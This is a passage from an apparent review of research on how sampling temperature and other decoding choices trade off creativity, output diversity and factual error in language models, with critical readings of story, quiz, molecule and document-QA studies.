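Going from greedy decoding to T = 2 added about 0.6 points of novelty and 0.5 points of difficulty. Both effects were small, and most of the stories remained easy to follow.

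Peeperkorn and colleagues call temperature's correlation with novelty weak and its correlation with coherence moderate, based on how much of the variation in ratings each statistical model explains (38.5% for novelty and 64.6% for coherence). But those percentages also reflect differences between participants, and the model for typicality explains 33.9% even though temperature has no significant effect on it. The slopes are a better guide, and by that measure higher temperatures raised novelty ratings slightly and lowered coherence ratings by about as much.

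The study is also small. The coherence result is only just significant, and raters agreed least about novelty. Some counted a switch to fantasy as novel, while others looked at the structure or the ending. The researchers did not ask anyone whether a story was creative or enjoyable, so the experiment tests conditions for creativity and does not measure engagement.

Other work also finds that a higher temperature helps only up to a point, if at all. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) defines novelty more strictly, requiring both original word sequences and good quality. The open model OLMo-7B, without any chat training, wrote stories, poems and solutions to practical puzzles at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. As the temperature increased, novelty first rose because the wording became more original, then fell because the quality declined. *Automated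 Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports no discernible correlation between temperature and "convergent creativity", which roughly means meeting the demands of the task.

### Different words, same story

Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far each one was from the greedy story. They compared wording by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. They compared content using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Edit distance was already high at low temperatures and rose little above T = 1. Similarity in content fell only slightly as the temperature rose, and the stories from different temperatures overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that a high temperature produces variety sooner in a small sample but does not widen the range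 of what the model can write.

A rough calculation shows why wording can vary much more than ideas. Suppose one token near the start determines the premise, and at T = 1 the most likely premise has a 95% chance and a single alternative has 5%. Each of the next 300 tokens has a most likely option at 90% and an alternative at 10%. Two stories will practically never match word for word, but they will share a premise about 90% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only lowers this to 78%, but it increases the number of places where the story departs from the most likely token from about 30 to 56. Any of these departures could make a sentence incoherent.

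Embeddings only partly solve the problem, because they also respond to phrasing. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from a task that asked for new fitness products. Two people suggested eating more fruit, in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and these had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Measures like this can exaggerate how repetitive models are compared with people.

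Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, avoided the problem by labeling the content of stories directly. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the entropy of these labels, which is zero if every story gets the same label and rises as the labels spread over more values.

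Larger models wrote more diverse stories than smaller ones before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but less diverse stories after it. Asking for several different stories in one reply increased diversity but did not close the gap. Springer and colleagues attribute the reversal to the narrow range of content in post-training examples, which larger models imitate more closely.

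Human taste may be another cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who compare answers for training data systematically favor familiar text, so the model learns to produce it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a finding by Hamilton and Mimno that the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories come from such preference data, not from pretraining text. If so, a model learned its stock characters much as it learned a wrong birth year, and raising the temperature can only make them somewhat less frequent.

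### Widening the range of ideas without more randomness

Springer and colleagues changed the training by putting short tags in front of each passage of the pretraining text, giving its topic, location, characters and so on. The model learned to predict the tags along with the text. In post-training, it learned to write good replies that fitted the tags but was not trained on the tags themselves, so its choice of tags stayed nearly as broad as before post-training. When asked for a story, the model first samples some tags, such as "Baghdad" for the location, and then writes a story to match.

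These are the diversity scores for models with 2.5 billion parameters, all at T = 1:

| Model | Diversity of stories |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 8.56 |
| After standard post-training | 6.88 |
| After post-training with tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, without sampling tags first | 7.01 |

The method recovered about 85% of the lost diversity. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for the standard model. Raising the standard model's temperature worked less well, because it lowered the quality of the stories, as judged by another AI model, and beyond a certain point added no diversity.

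People might rate the stories lower than the AI judge did. One sample story opens with soaring crime and a "sudden, alarming decline in the medical field", which is less familiar than the usual cottage in the moonlight but not obviously better. The method also requires pretraining a model from scratch, so nobody can apply it to a finished chatbot.

Deng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten fitness ideas in each of 99 separate sessions at a temperature of 1, and gave 99 people the same task. The researchers sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The people covered 208 combinations and the model covered 89. The model still covered fewer than the people at a higher temperature.

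Giving each session a different persona, drawn at random from a large collection, did close the gap between the model and people. One session answered as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, another as an award-winning ink chemist. Coverage rose from 89 combinations to 208, the same as for the people. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it to only 164. Deng and colleagues suggest that such figures lie close together in what the model has learned, whereas a random stranger leads it to something new.

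A drawback of personas was that each session tended to stick to its own theme. In a second experiment, the model wrote short titles, revised them to be more different from each other, and then wrote out the ideas. Combined with ordinary personas, this method produced more diverse ideas than people did.

Personas may be more useful with newer models. In groups of ten sessions without personas, the first ideas covered an average of 8.7 of the 28 individual categories with GPT-4o and 4.2 with the newer gpt-5.6-sol, compared with 14.3 for people. Ordinary personas still increased diversity in the newer model. These results are for product ideas, and personas might help less with story plots.

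Some prompts increase variety but lower quality, as a higher temperature does. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared this on four recent models with its own method, which gives the model a varied set of creative cues. It reports that asking for probabilities produced more diverse answers than the cues did, but lowered an AI judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The cues beat ordinary prompting on quality in all four models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities works no better than just asking for many answers at once. Changing the language a model reasons in also increases diversity. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a mixture of languages at T = 1 gave about as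 much diversity as English at T = 2.

### Human ratings depend on the task

If people prefer sampled text in general, they should prefer it in every kind of writing. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, found that they do not. Five people rated each of 200 texts per decoding method, on a scale of eight points. The dialogue score averages how well a reply fits the conversation and how natural it sounds, and the summary score averages overall quality and accuracy. For stories, the table gives the share that ended in a repeated phrase, using GPT-2 Medium:

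| Decoding method | Dialogue rating | News summary rating | Stories stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.7 | 3.7 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, five texts | 4.5 | 5.2 | 90.7% |
| Diverse beam search | 4.7 | 5.1 | 97.8% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.5% |
| Top-p 0.85 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.7% |
| Full vocabulary, T = 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.1% |

(Diverse beam search penalizes the partial texts for resembling one another.)

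Raters preferred beam search's summaries to those from every other method and to those written by people. A summary has to match its source, and sampling from the full vocabulary did terribly on this task. The methods without randomness also did well in dialogue.

The order was reversed for stories. Raters scored them for fluency and naturalness, and for nearly every prompt they ranked the best story from greedy decoding or beam search below the worst one from a sampling method. This is because almost all the stories produced without sampling got stuck repeating the same text, as the last column shows.

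Wiher and colleagues found that quality and diversity rise together in stories, but much of this pattern comes from comparing stories broken by repetition with stories that aren't. The result supports using some randomness with a model like GPT-2, but not raising the temperature further once the repetition has gone. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to rate how interesting the text was, on any task.

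### Whether people want to keep reading

DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, did measure interest, and they varied only top-p. They trained GPT-2 Medium on stories from a Reddit forum where users answer one another's writing prompts. For each of 100 prompts, the model wrote one story at each of seven settings, from greedy decoding to sampling from the full vocabulary. Five people rated each of the 700 stories on a four-point scale. The top score for interest meant that a reader would want to keep reading the story and might show it to a friend. Of the published experiments on stories, this one comes closest to directly testing whether diversity raises engagement.

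Interest rose with p until p = 0.9. The increases up to 0.7 were statistically significant, but the later changes, from 0.7 to 0.9, 0.95 and 1, were not. Ratings for fluency, coherence and relevance to the prompt were highest at 0.7. So readers clearly preferred moderate variety to very little, but had no clear preference between moderate and high variety. Raters agreed little on any of the four qualities, which would make a small effect hard to detect.

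The stories for one prompt, about an office where the staff fight to the death at noon each day, illustrate what the raters read. Greedy decoding produced "hey" over and over. At p = 0.3, the narrator was nervous, then nervous about the job, then nervous about the pay. At p = 0.9, a chandelier crashed down as two figures entered a darkened room. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced a story in which a man named Chad had a "Melatonin Impaired Heart implant" and there was no office battle.

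DeLucia and colleagues noticed that high settings made the stories more vivid but also more uneven, often either better or worse than those at 0.7. An average score doesn't show this variation. A high setting might suit a writer who generates ten openings and keeps one better than a reader who gets a single story.

They also tried to make the stories less generic without widening the set of candidate words. For the first 20 tokens of each story, the model chose according to

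$$\log p(\text{story}\mid\text{prompt})-\lambda\log p(\text{story})$$

The second term penalizes text that would be probable regardless of the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With top-p fixed at 0.7, a λ of 0.1 significantly raised ratings of interest, fluency and coherence. At 0.2, interest was slightly higher but fluency began to fall, and stronger penalties mostly lowered the ratings. The researchers also saw more cursing, violence and dark humor as λ increased, which may be part of what readers found interesting.

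Comments from a later human study of samplers are more favorable to high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examines a comparison between basic sampling and min-p, a method that drops any token much less probable than the top one. One participant found basic sampling more engaging, and another praised its elaborate descriptions at T = 3. A third thought it gave the most varied stories but found all the methods about equally creative, because nearly every story took place on another world. These comments were selected to show that some participants preferred basic sampling, so they don't indicate how many did.

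Ratings from paid readers don't measure how much people use a chatbot. No published experiment seems to have changed only a chatbot's sampling settings and then measured whether people continued the conversation or came back. Companies run live tests of engagement, but they usually compare whole models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested successive retrained versions of Meta's social chatbots, and *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared different chat systems on retention and time spent, so neither can isolate the effect of sampling.

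The study closest to such a test used app designs instead of text. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied a Google tool that turns a written description into app screens. In the experimental version, the model proposed three visual styles and three image ideas, ranging from safe to unusual, and the system picked one of each at random. The settings for generating the code stayed the same.

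The live test ran for 54 days and covered 3.39 million tasks. Users asked for corrections at almost the same rate with ordinary designs (37.91%) and varied ones (38.05%). Negative ratings fell by 14.6%, but this was within the margin of error. Daily use was 1.3% lower with the varied designs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.5%).

This does not show that variety puts people off, because the extra planning step also made the tool slower and slightly more prone to server errors. Zhang, Bui and colleagues also could not rule out that the two groups of users differed from the start. The settings in the live product may have been a poor choice too. In earlier tests of styles and images separately on short prompts, an AI judge preferred the ordinary designs at both temperatures later used in the product.

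## Quiz answers and scientific ideas: creativity and error measured together

Experiments on encyclopedic text measured error, while experiments on stories measured novelty. Researchers have to measure both in the same answers to learn how much error increases when creativity does. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) did this with quiz questions in *Shakespearean Sparks*, and other groups have since tried it with proposals for new technologies and with molecules.

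### Fifty answers to each question

He and colleagues used four open models from Meta's Llama family, with 1, 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They took 600 questions from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts, and 256 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Every question had at least three accepted answers. The models answered each question 50 times at T = 0.6 and 50 times at T = 1.

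The hallucination score is the share of responses that contain none of the accepted answers. To measure creativity, software turns each correct response into an embedding and compares it with the distinct correct responses found so far. A response counts as a repeat if its similarity to any of them is at least 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Otherwise, it starts a new group. The creativity score is the number of groups, so a model that gives the same correct answer 50 times scores 1.

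With the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, both scores rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1. He and colleagues describe the two as rising in proportion, but two temperatures are too few to show that. The creativity score would eventually fall if the temperature kept rising, because only correct responses can form groups and a model that writes gibberish gives no correct responses.

The researchers also collected answers from the models' intermediate layers, which they expected to be less certain and therefore more varied. They used *LayerSkip* (2024), a method for producing text without running every layer. The best balance between the two scores came at layer 8 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 4 of 40 in the largest one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it came at layer 30, near the end, but they still recommend stopping much earlier to save computation.

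These single-layer results need some caution. He and colleagues say they sampled from the earlier layers by speculative decoding, which in *LayerSkip* means that the early layers draft the text and the remaining layers check and correct it. If the later layers corrected these drafts, the answers do not show what an early layer would produce alone.

### How the weights decide the best setting

The "best balance" is the setting with the highest combined score:

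$$S=w_c\,C+w_h\,(1-H)$$

Here *H* is the error rate, *C* is the creativity score after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, and the two weights add up to one. He and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Suppose that setting A produces 20% errors and a rescaled creativity of 0.5, while setting B produces 40% errors and a creativity of 1:

| Setting | Errors | Creativity | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% of the weight on accuracy |
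|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| B | 40% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher once accuracy has more than about 71% of the weight. No experiment can settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on how many wrong answers someone would accept in exchange for another distinct correct one. A novelist collecting ideas could reasonably accept more than a pharmacist checking a dose. The layer or temperature reported as optimal is therefore optimal only for people who share the researchers' weights.

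The rescaling also gives the least varied setting in the comparison a creativity of 0 and the most varied one a creativity of 1. With equal weights, the least varied setting scores at most 0.5, even if all its answers are correct, and the most varied one scores at least 0.5, even if nearly all its answers are wrong.

The ranking of two settings can also depend on which other settings are in the comparison. If the least varied setting produces one group of correct answers, A produces two and B produces three, their creativity values are those in the table. If a setting that produces 11 groups is then added, A's creativity drops to 0.1 and B's to 0.2, even though their answers are the same. With equal weights, A now ranks above B, with a score of 0.45 to B's 0.40.

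### Counting names as ideas

A quiz question usually has one right answer, so it is odd that models can answer it both correctly and creatively. *TriviaQA*, the paper in which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) introduced the dataset of that name, defines a single correct answer to each question. In a sample of 200 questions, 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. He and colleagues, however, chose the dataset because they say each question typically has several acceptable answers.

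The additional accepted answers are other names for the same thing. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 per answer. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber, 2021) prints a random sample of these lists. Accepted answers include "Ken Bates" and "Kenneth Bates" for the man who bought Chelsea football club for £1 in 1982, and "10" and "ten" for the number of Grand Slam tournaments Jimmy Connors won, to the nearest two. The only two accepted answers for the island where St Aidan lived are "Lindisfarne" and "LINDISFARNE". By requiring three or more accepted answers, He and colleagues mostly selected questions about things with several names.

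Natural Questions is a somewhat better test. Some of its alternative answers also differ only in wording. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, point out that one annotator might mark "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin". Other alternatives come from ambiguous questions. For example, the answer to when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA could be 1995 or 2001, and the answer to who said the line about a rose by any other name could be Juliet or Shakespeare. A few questions, such as who invented calculus, do have several different answers, but a model shows little inventiveness by sometimes giving Newton and sometimes Leibniz.

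The grouping step is meant to merge different wordings of the same answer, and it probably does so in many of the simplest cases. It is unreliable for longer responses, because embeddings also reflect phrasing, as Deng and colleagues showed with fitness ideas. The quiz responses could run to 50 tokens, and any response with an accepted name counted as correct, whatever else it contained. Two responses could both name Ken Bates, for example, but one could add a false profession and the other a false birthplace. Both would count as correct, and these details could put them in separate groups, which would raise the creativity score.

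The hallucination score has a similar weakness, since a correct answer that is missing from the list counts as an error. Si and colleagues report that in a 2020 competition, people judged nearly a third of the answers that did not match the official ones to be definitely or possibly correct. A higher temperature produces more unusual wording, so it could raise both scores without producing new ideas or more falsehoods. Real errors very likely increased too, as they did in encyclopedic text, but the experiment can't show how much of either rise is real. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of creativity is narrow and does not fully consider novelty.

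They also report that larger models are both more creative and more prone to hallucination, with the 13-billion-parameter model highest on both scores. Lee and colleagues found instead that errors in encyclopedic text fell steadily with model size. Lee and colleagues' comparison is the better one because its five models shared the same training data. The four Llama models come from different generations, and the largest is older than the 1- and 8-billion-parameter ones, so its errors may reflect its age more than its size.

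### Proposals for new technologies

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced HIC-Bench, a set of 100 open-ended design problems from ten scientific fields. One problem is to design a transportation technology that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic congestion. Each model gave ten answers to each problem, with a limit of 70 tokens per answer.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value. An answer that scores at least 4 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility is an "intelligent hallucination". One with factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles is a "defective hallucination", but most answers fit neither definition.

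Both names are misleading, and "useful" and "defective" would describe the categories more accurately. An intelligent hallucination is a highly rated proposal, such as roads with magnetic grids that let superconducting cars hover above them. It describes something that does not exist yet, as any proposal for a new technology must. Defective answers include irrelevant ones, such as a response to the levitation problem that contained nothing false but recommended working with local governments.

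Yang and colleagues compared five models at two temperatures:

| Model | Useful, T = 0.4 | Useful, T = 1 | Defective, T = 0.4 | Defective, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.4% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 9.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 6.6% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 8.7% |

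The higher temperature produced more useful and more defective answers in every model. With 1,000 answers per cell, most of these changes are small enough to be chance on their own, but all five models are fairly unlikely to have moved the same way on both measures by chance. This is the best evidence so far that temperature affects creativity and error together. The ratio of added useful answers to added defective ones varied between models. Per 1,000 answers, GPT-4o gained 25 useful ones and 7 defective ones, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 10 useful ones and 18 defective ones.

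The results for the two Qwen models also contradict the claim that larger models hallucinate more. At T = 1, the 14-billion-parameter version gave about five times as many defective answers as the 72-billion-parameter version.

Like the quiz study, HIC-Bench combines its measures in one score. If *U* is the share of useful answers and *D* the share of defective ones, the score is

$$0.6\,U+0.4\,(1-D-U)=0.4+0.2\,U-0.4\,D$$

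Replacing an ordinary answer with a defective one therefore lowers the score twice as much as replacing it with a useful one raises it. By this measure, the higher temperature was slightly better for GPT-4o and slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.

For uses that require accuracy, Yang and colleagues changed the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9, which turns the score into 0.9 − 0.8*U* − 0.9*D*. Under this formula, a useful answer lowers the score almost as much as a defective one. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, gave useful answers 52.6% of the time and defective ones 1.2% of the time. It scores 47%, far below GPT-4o's 81%, because it gave more useful answers. Its rate of defective answers was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, yet the researchers conclude that it has trouble maintaining precision.

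Changing the prompt had a bigger effect than changing the temperature. The standard prompt required answers to be novel, valuable, feasible under current science and strictly logical. When Yang and colleagues dropped the last two requirements, GPT-4o's useful answers rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and its defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. All six models improved on both measures. Giving the models reference text about the relevant science reduced defective answers in all six, but also reduced useful ones. So the rates of useful and defective answers can rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions, depending on what the experimenter changes.

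These results rely on judge models that also wrote some of the answers they judged. People reviewed 600 answers about artificial intelligence and agreed with 85% of the models' "useful" labels and 96% of their "defective" ones. That is reasonable agreement, but the "useful" category depends on taste, and the differences between temperatures are a few points at most.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) used a simpler test and found a worse trade-off at high temperature. It gave models 539 cues and scored their responses for novelty and appropriateness. Across models, more novelty came with a greater loss of appropriateness at the higher temperature, where GPT-4 gave invalid responses to 68 of the cues.

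### Molecules that a program can check

Chemistry offers a way to avoid judging ideas by taste. Language models can write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text, so that ethanol is "CCO". Software can then check whether the string describes a possible molecule and estimate its properties. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, used this to measure several things separately:

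- Validity is the share of strings that describe a chemically possible molecule.
- Success is the share that are valid and also meet the request.
- Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules left after removing duplicates.
- Diversity is the average structural difference between pairs of valid molecules.

For the temperature test, the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for molecules that are easy to synthesize, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Diversity rose across almost the whole range. Validity and success held steady or improved slightly up to about T = 1, then fell noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5. The results below 1 are a clear counterexample to the idea that every gain in variety brings more errors, though they come from one model and one task.

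The task was also easy. At T = 1, 87.2% of the strings were valid and 84.6% met the request, so about 97% of the valid molecules met it. A harder request might have revealed a drawback at lower temperatures. When the same model had to design molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor, more than 99% of the valid ones were unique, but fewer than 2% of all strings succeeded.

Comparisons between models suggest a stronger trade-off. Across models and tasks, the correlation between validity and diversity was −0.80. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, succeeded 99.4% of the time when asked for easily synthesized molecules, but only 12% of its valid molecules were unique. Tao and colleagues therefore also counted the molecules that were successful, unique and absent from their reference collections of known molecules. These made up an average of 55.6% of the smaller model's output and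 20.5% of the larger model's across four tasks. The larger model made fewer errors but had less variety, which also conflicts with the quiz study's claim about model size.

All the models in that comparison ran at T = 1. A model that repeats itself this much and rarely fails might benefit from a higher temperature, but the researchers varied the temperature only for the smaller model.

Adding example molecules to the prompt had a similar effect to using a larger model. With ten known binders in the prompt, GPT-3.5's success rate on the dopamine task rose from 15% to 54%. Most of the extra successes were duplicates or already known, so the share of molecules that were successful, new and unique rose only from 15% to 19%.

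Raising the temperature helped less with product ideas. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1 to 1.5 for GPT-4o's fitness ideas, the number of combinations covered rose only from 89 to 97. At a temperature of 2, the text was often too garbled to classify.

### Whether false descriptions can help prediction

All these studies treat errors as harmful. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether false text can itself be useful. They asked seven models to describe molecules in plain English, which the models did badly, and then put the descriptions into prompts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV. For comparison, they used prompts with only the SMILES string, with descriptions from the specialized model MolT5, and with facts from the PubChem database.

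The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%. These are averages over five datasets for the two models that benefited most:

| Model answering the questions | SMILES only | With PubChem facts | With another model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.7% | 64.1% | 57.5% (from Llama 3) |
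| Falcon3-Mamba, 7 billion parameters | 44.1% | 45.5% | 53.7% (from GPT-4o) |

Both models improved by a large margin, but they started out worse than guessing. Reversing every prediction from the SMILES-only prompts would give scores of 58.3% with Llama 3.1 and 55.9% with Falcon3-Mamba, better than either model did with the false descriptions. For five of the seven models, the PubChem facts gave the best average in the main comparison. Those facts include the molecule's name, which may have let a model use training text about the drug.

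The experiment also can't separate the effect of false statements from that of the true ones around them. Yuan and colleagues scored each description's accuracy by comparing it with one generated by another model, MolT5, so a correct statement that MolT5 left out could lower the score. They collected 18,872 descriptions that had helped Falcon3-Mamba and found that 85% got the molecule's structure wrong. This would be evidence for the value of such errors only if unhelpful descriptions contained fewer of them.

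Raising Llama 3.1's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered its descriptions' agreement with MolT5, but the accuracy of the predictions changed by less than three points and in no consistent direction. If errors made the descriptions helpful, the predictions should have become more accurate as errors increased.

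## Newer models: temperature changes error rates only a little

The largest measured effects of sampling on factual accuracy come from older models trained only to predict the next token. In those models, greedy decoding lowered error rates by 12 to 15 points compared with ordinary top-p sampling. The accuracy of post-trained chatbots usually changes by a few points at most between T = 0 and T = 1, and some are more accurate with a little randomness.

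### Thirty-five models and a set of invented documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026, Kamiwaza AI) reports the largest experiment, which covered 35 open models with 1 to 480 billion parameters, the newest from late 2025. A program filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. The database supplied the right answer to every question, so software could score the models' answers without a human or AI judge.

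Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others for a count, total or comparison across several. The rest asked about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document omits, so any specific answer to these is a fabrication. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. All the models worked with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000.

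With the shortest documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points in overall accuracy. The most sensitive models were Llama 3.2 3B, at 8.8 points, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 7.9, so even a large model could be sensitive to temperature. Temperature mattered most for questions that combined several documents, where the difference was up to 12 points.

The choice of model and the length of the documents mattered far more than temperature. The worst model scored 24.8% and the best 97.4%. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of the trap questions with 32,000 tokens of documents and to about 70% with 200,000. Models that were good at finding facts could still often invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but at their best settings Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM to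 3.4%. Roig suspects that some developers train their models specifically to resist fabrication.

### Whether a higher temperature reduces fabrication

Roig also concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination in most models. Roig bases this on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, 48 of which (53%) had their lowest fabrication rate at a temperature above zero.

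This count pits three temperatures against one. If temperature made no difference and each of the four settings were equally likely to come out best, a setting above zero would win 75% of the time, and T = 0 would win about 22 or 23 of the 90 contests. It won more than that on every measure:

| Measure | Wins for T = 0, out of 90 | Wins for the three higher settings together |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
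| Facts from a single document | 42 | 48 |
| Least fabrication | 42 | 48 |
| Questions across several documents | 51 | 39 |

So the count does not show that a higher temperature helps, nor does it quite show that T = 0 is best. Eight runs at T = 0 give nearly the same answers each time, so their average still reflects any good or bad luck in those answers. At the other settings, averaging eight different samples smooths the luck out. In the extreme case, the three smoothed averages are close together and the T = 0 score is either above or below all of them. T = 0 would then come first about half the time, or in 45 of the 90 comparisons, even if temperature had no effect. Compared with 45, its 42 first places for fabrication are unremarkable, and its 54 for accuracy are only mildly suggestive. The 90 comparisons also overlap heavily, because many involve the same model on a different machine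 or with longer documents.

The size of the differences is more informative than the number of wins. For each model, Roig lists the fabrication rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and the lowest rate at any setting. With the shortest documents, the two rates differ by less than one percentage point in 28 of the 35 models. The biggest difference is 3.5 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricates about half the time.

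Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. Two servers with the same hardware ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 and produced fabrication rates of 21.6% and 24.0%. Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable, since small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Where a trend does appear, fabrication can rise with temperature, as traditionally expected. With 128,000 tokens of documents on one type of hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 7.7% of the time at T = 0 and 9.8% at T = 1.

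### Endless repetition at T = 0

Roig's case against T = 0 is much stronger when it comes to answers that never end. The experiment flagged any answer that ran into the maximum output length, which usually meant that the model had started repeating itself. With the shortest documents this almost never happened, but with longer ones it became common in some models, and the rate fell as the temperature rose:

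| Model | Document tokens | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.1% | 10.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

Holtzman and colleagues found the same loops in GPT-2. Newer models mostly avoid them in short texts, but still produce them when given a hundred thousand tokens of documents.

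The paper's headline figure, that loops were 48 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1, comes from GLM 4.7, whose loop rate fell from 2.6% to almost zero. The 12-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B matters more to users. It is also larger than nearly all the accuracy differences between temperatures, so T = 0 is a bad choice for that model at that document length, even for someone who cares only about reliability.

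Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. The table only weakly supports 0.4, which removed about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's loops and an even smaller share of Qwen3 Next's. With short documents, there are hardly any loops to remove.

### Law, medicine, research and code

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in open-ended conversations, which are less artificial than documents written from templates. The models answered questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an AI judge searched the web and read the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the citation was wrong or the source did not fully support it. An answer containing code failed if it relied on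 a nonexistent package or function.

The researchers ran most models at T = 0 and repeated the test at other temperatures for two of them. These are the hallucination rates:

| Subject | GLM-4.7, T = 0 | GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM-4.7, T = 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
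| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Code | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Average error rates barely change with temperature. GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions changes by almost 5 points between T = 0.6 and T = 1, but the rate at T = 0 lies between the two, so there is no steady trend. In research and medicine, the rates are already so high that they could not rise much. This does not explain the result for code, where Claude's error rate could have risen much further but did not increase.

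Other changes had large effects in the same test. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and in 25.7% with the most reasoning effort. Fan and colleagues also cite work on clinical decisions by Omar and colleagues, who found that a temperature of zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

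However, the test is too coarse to detect a very small effect. Each rate outside programming is based on at most 1,500 claims. Even if those claims were independent, a rate of 68% would have a margin of error of more than 2 points, and claims from the same conversation are not independent.

### A small but steady decline

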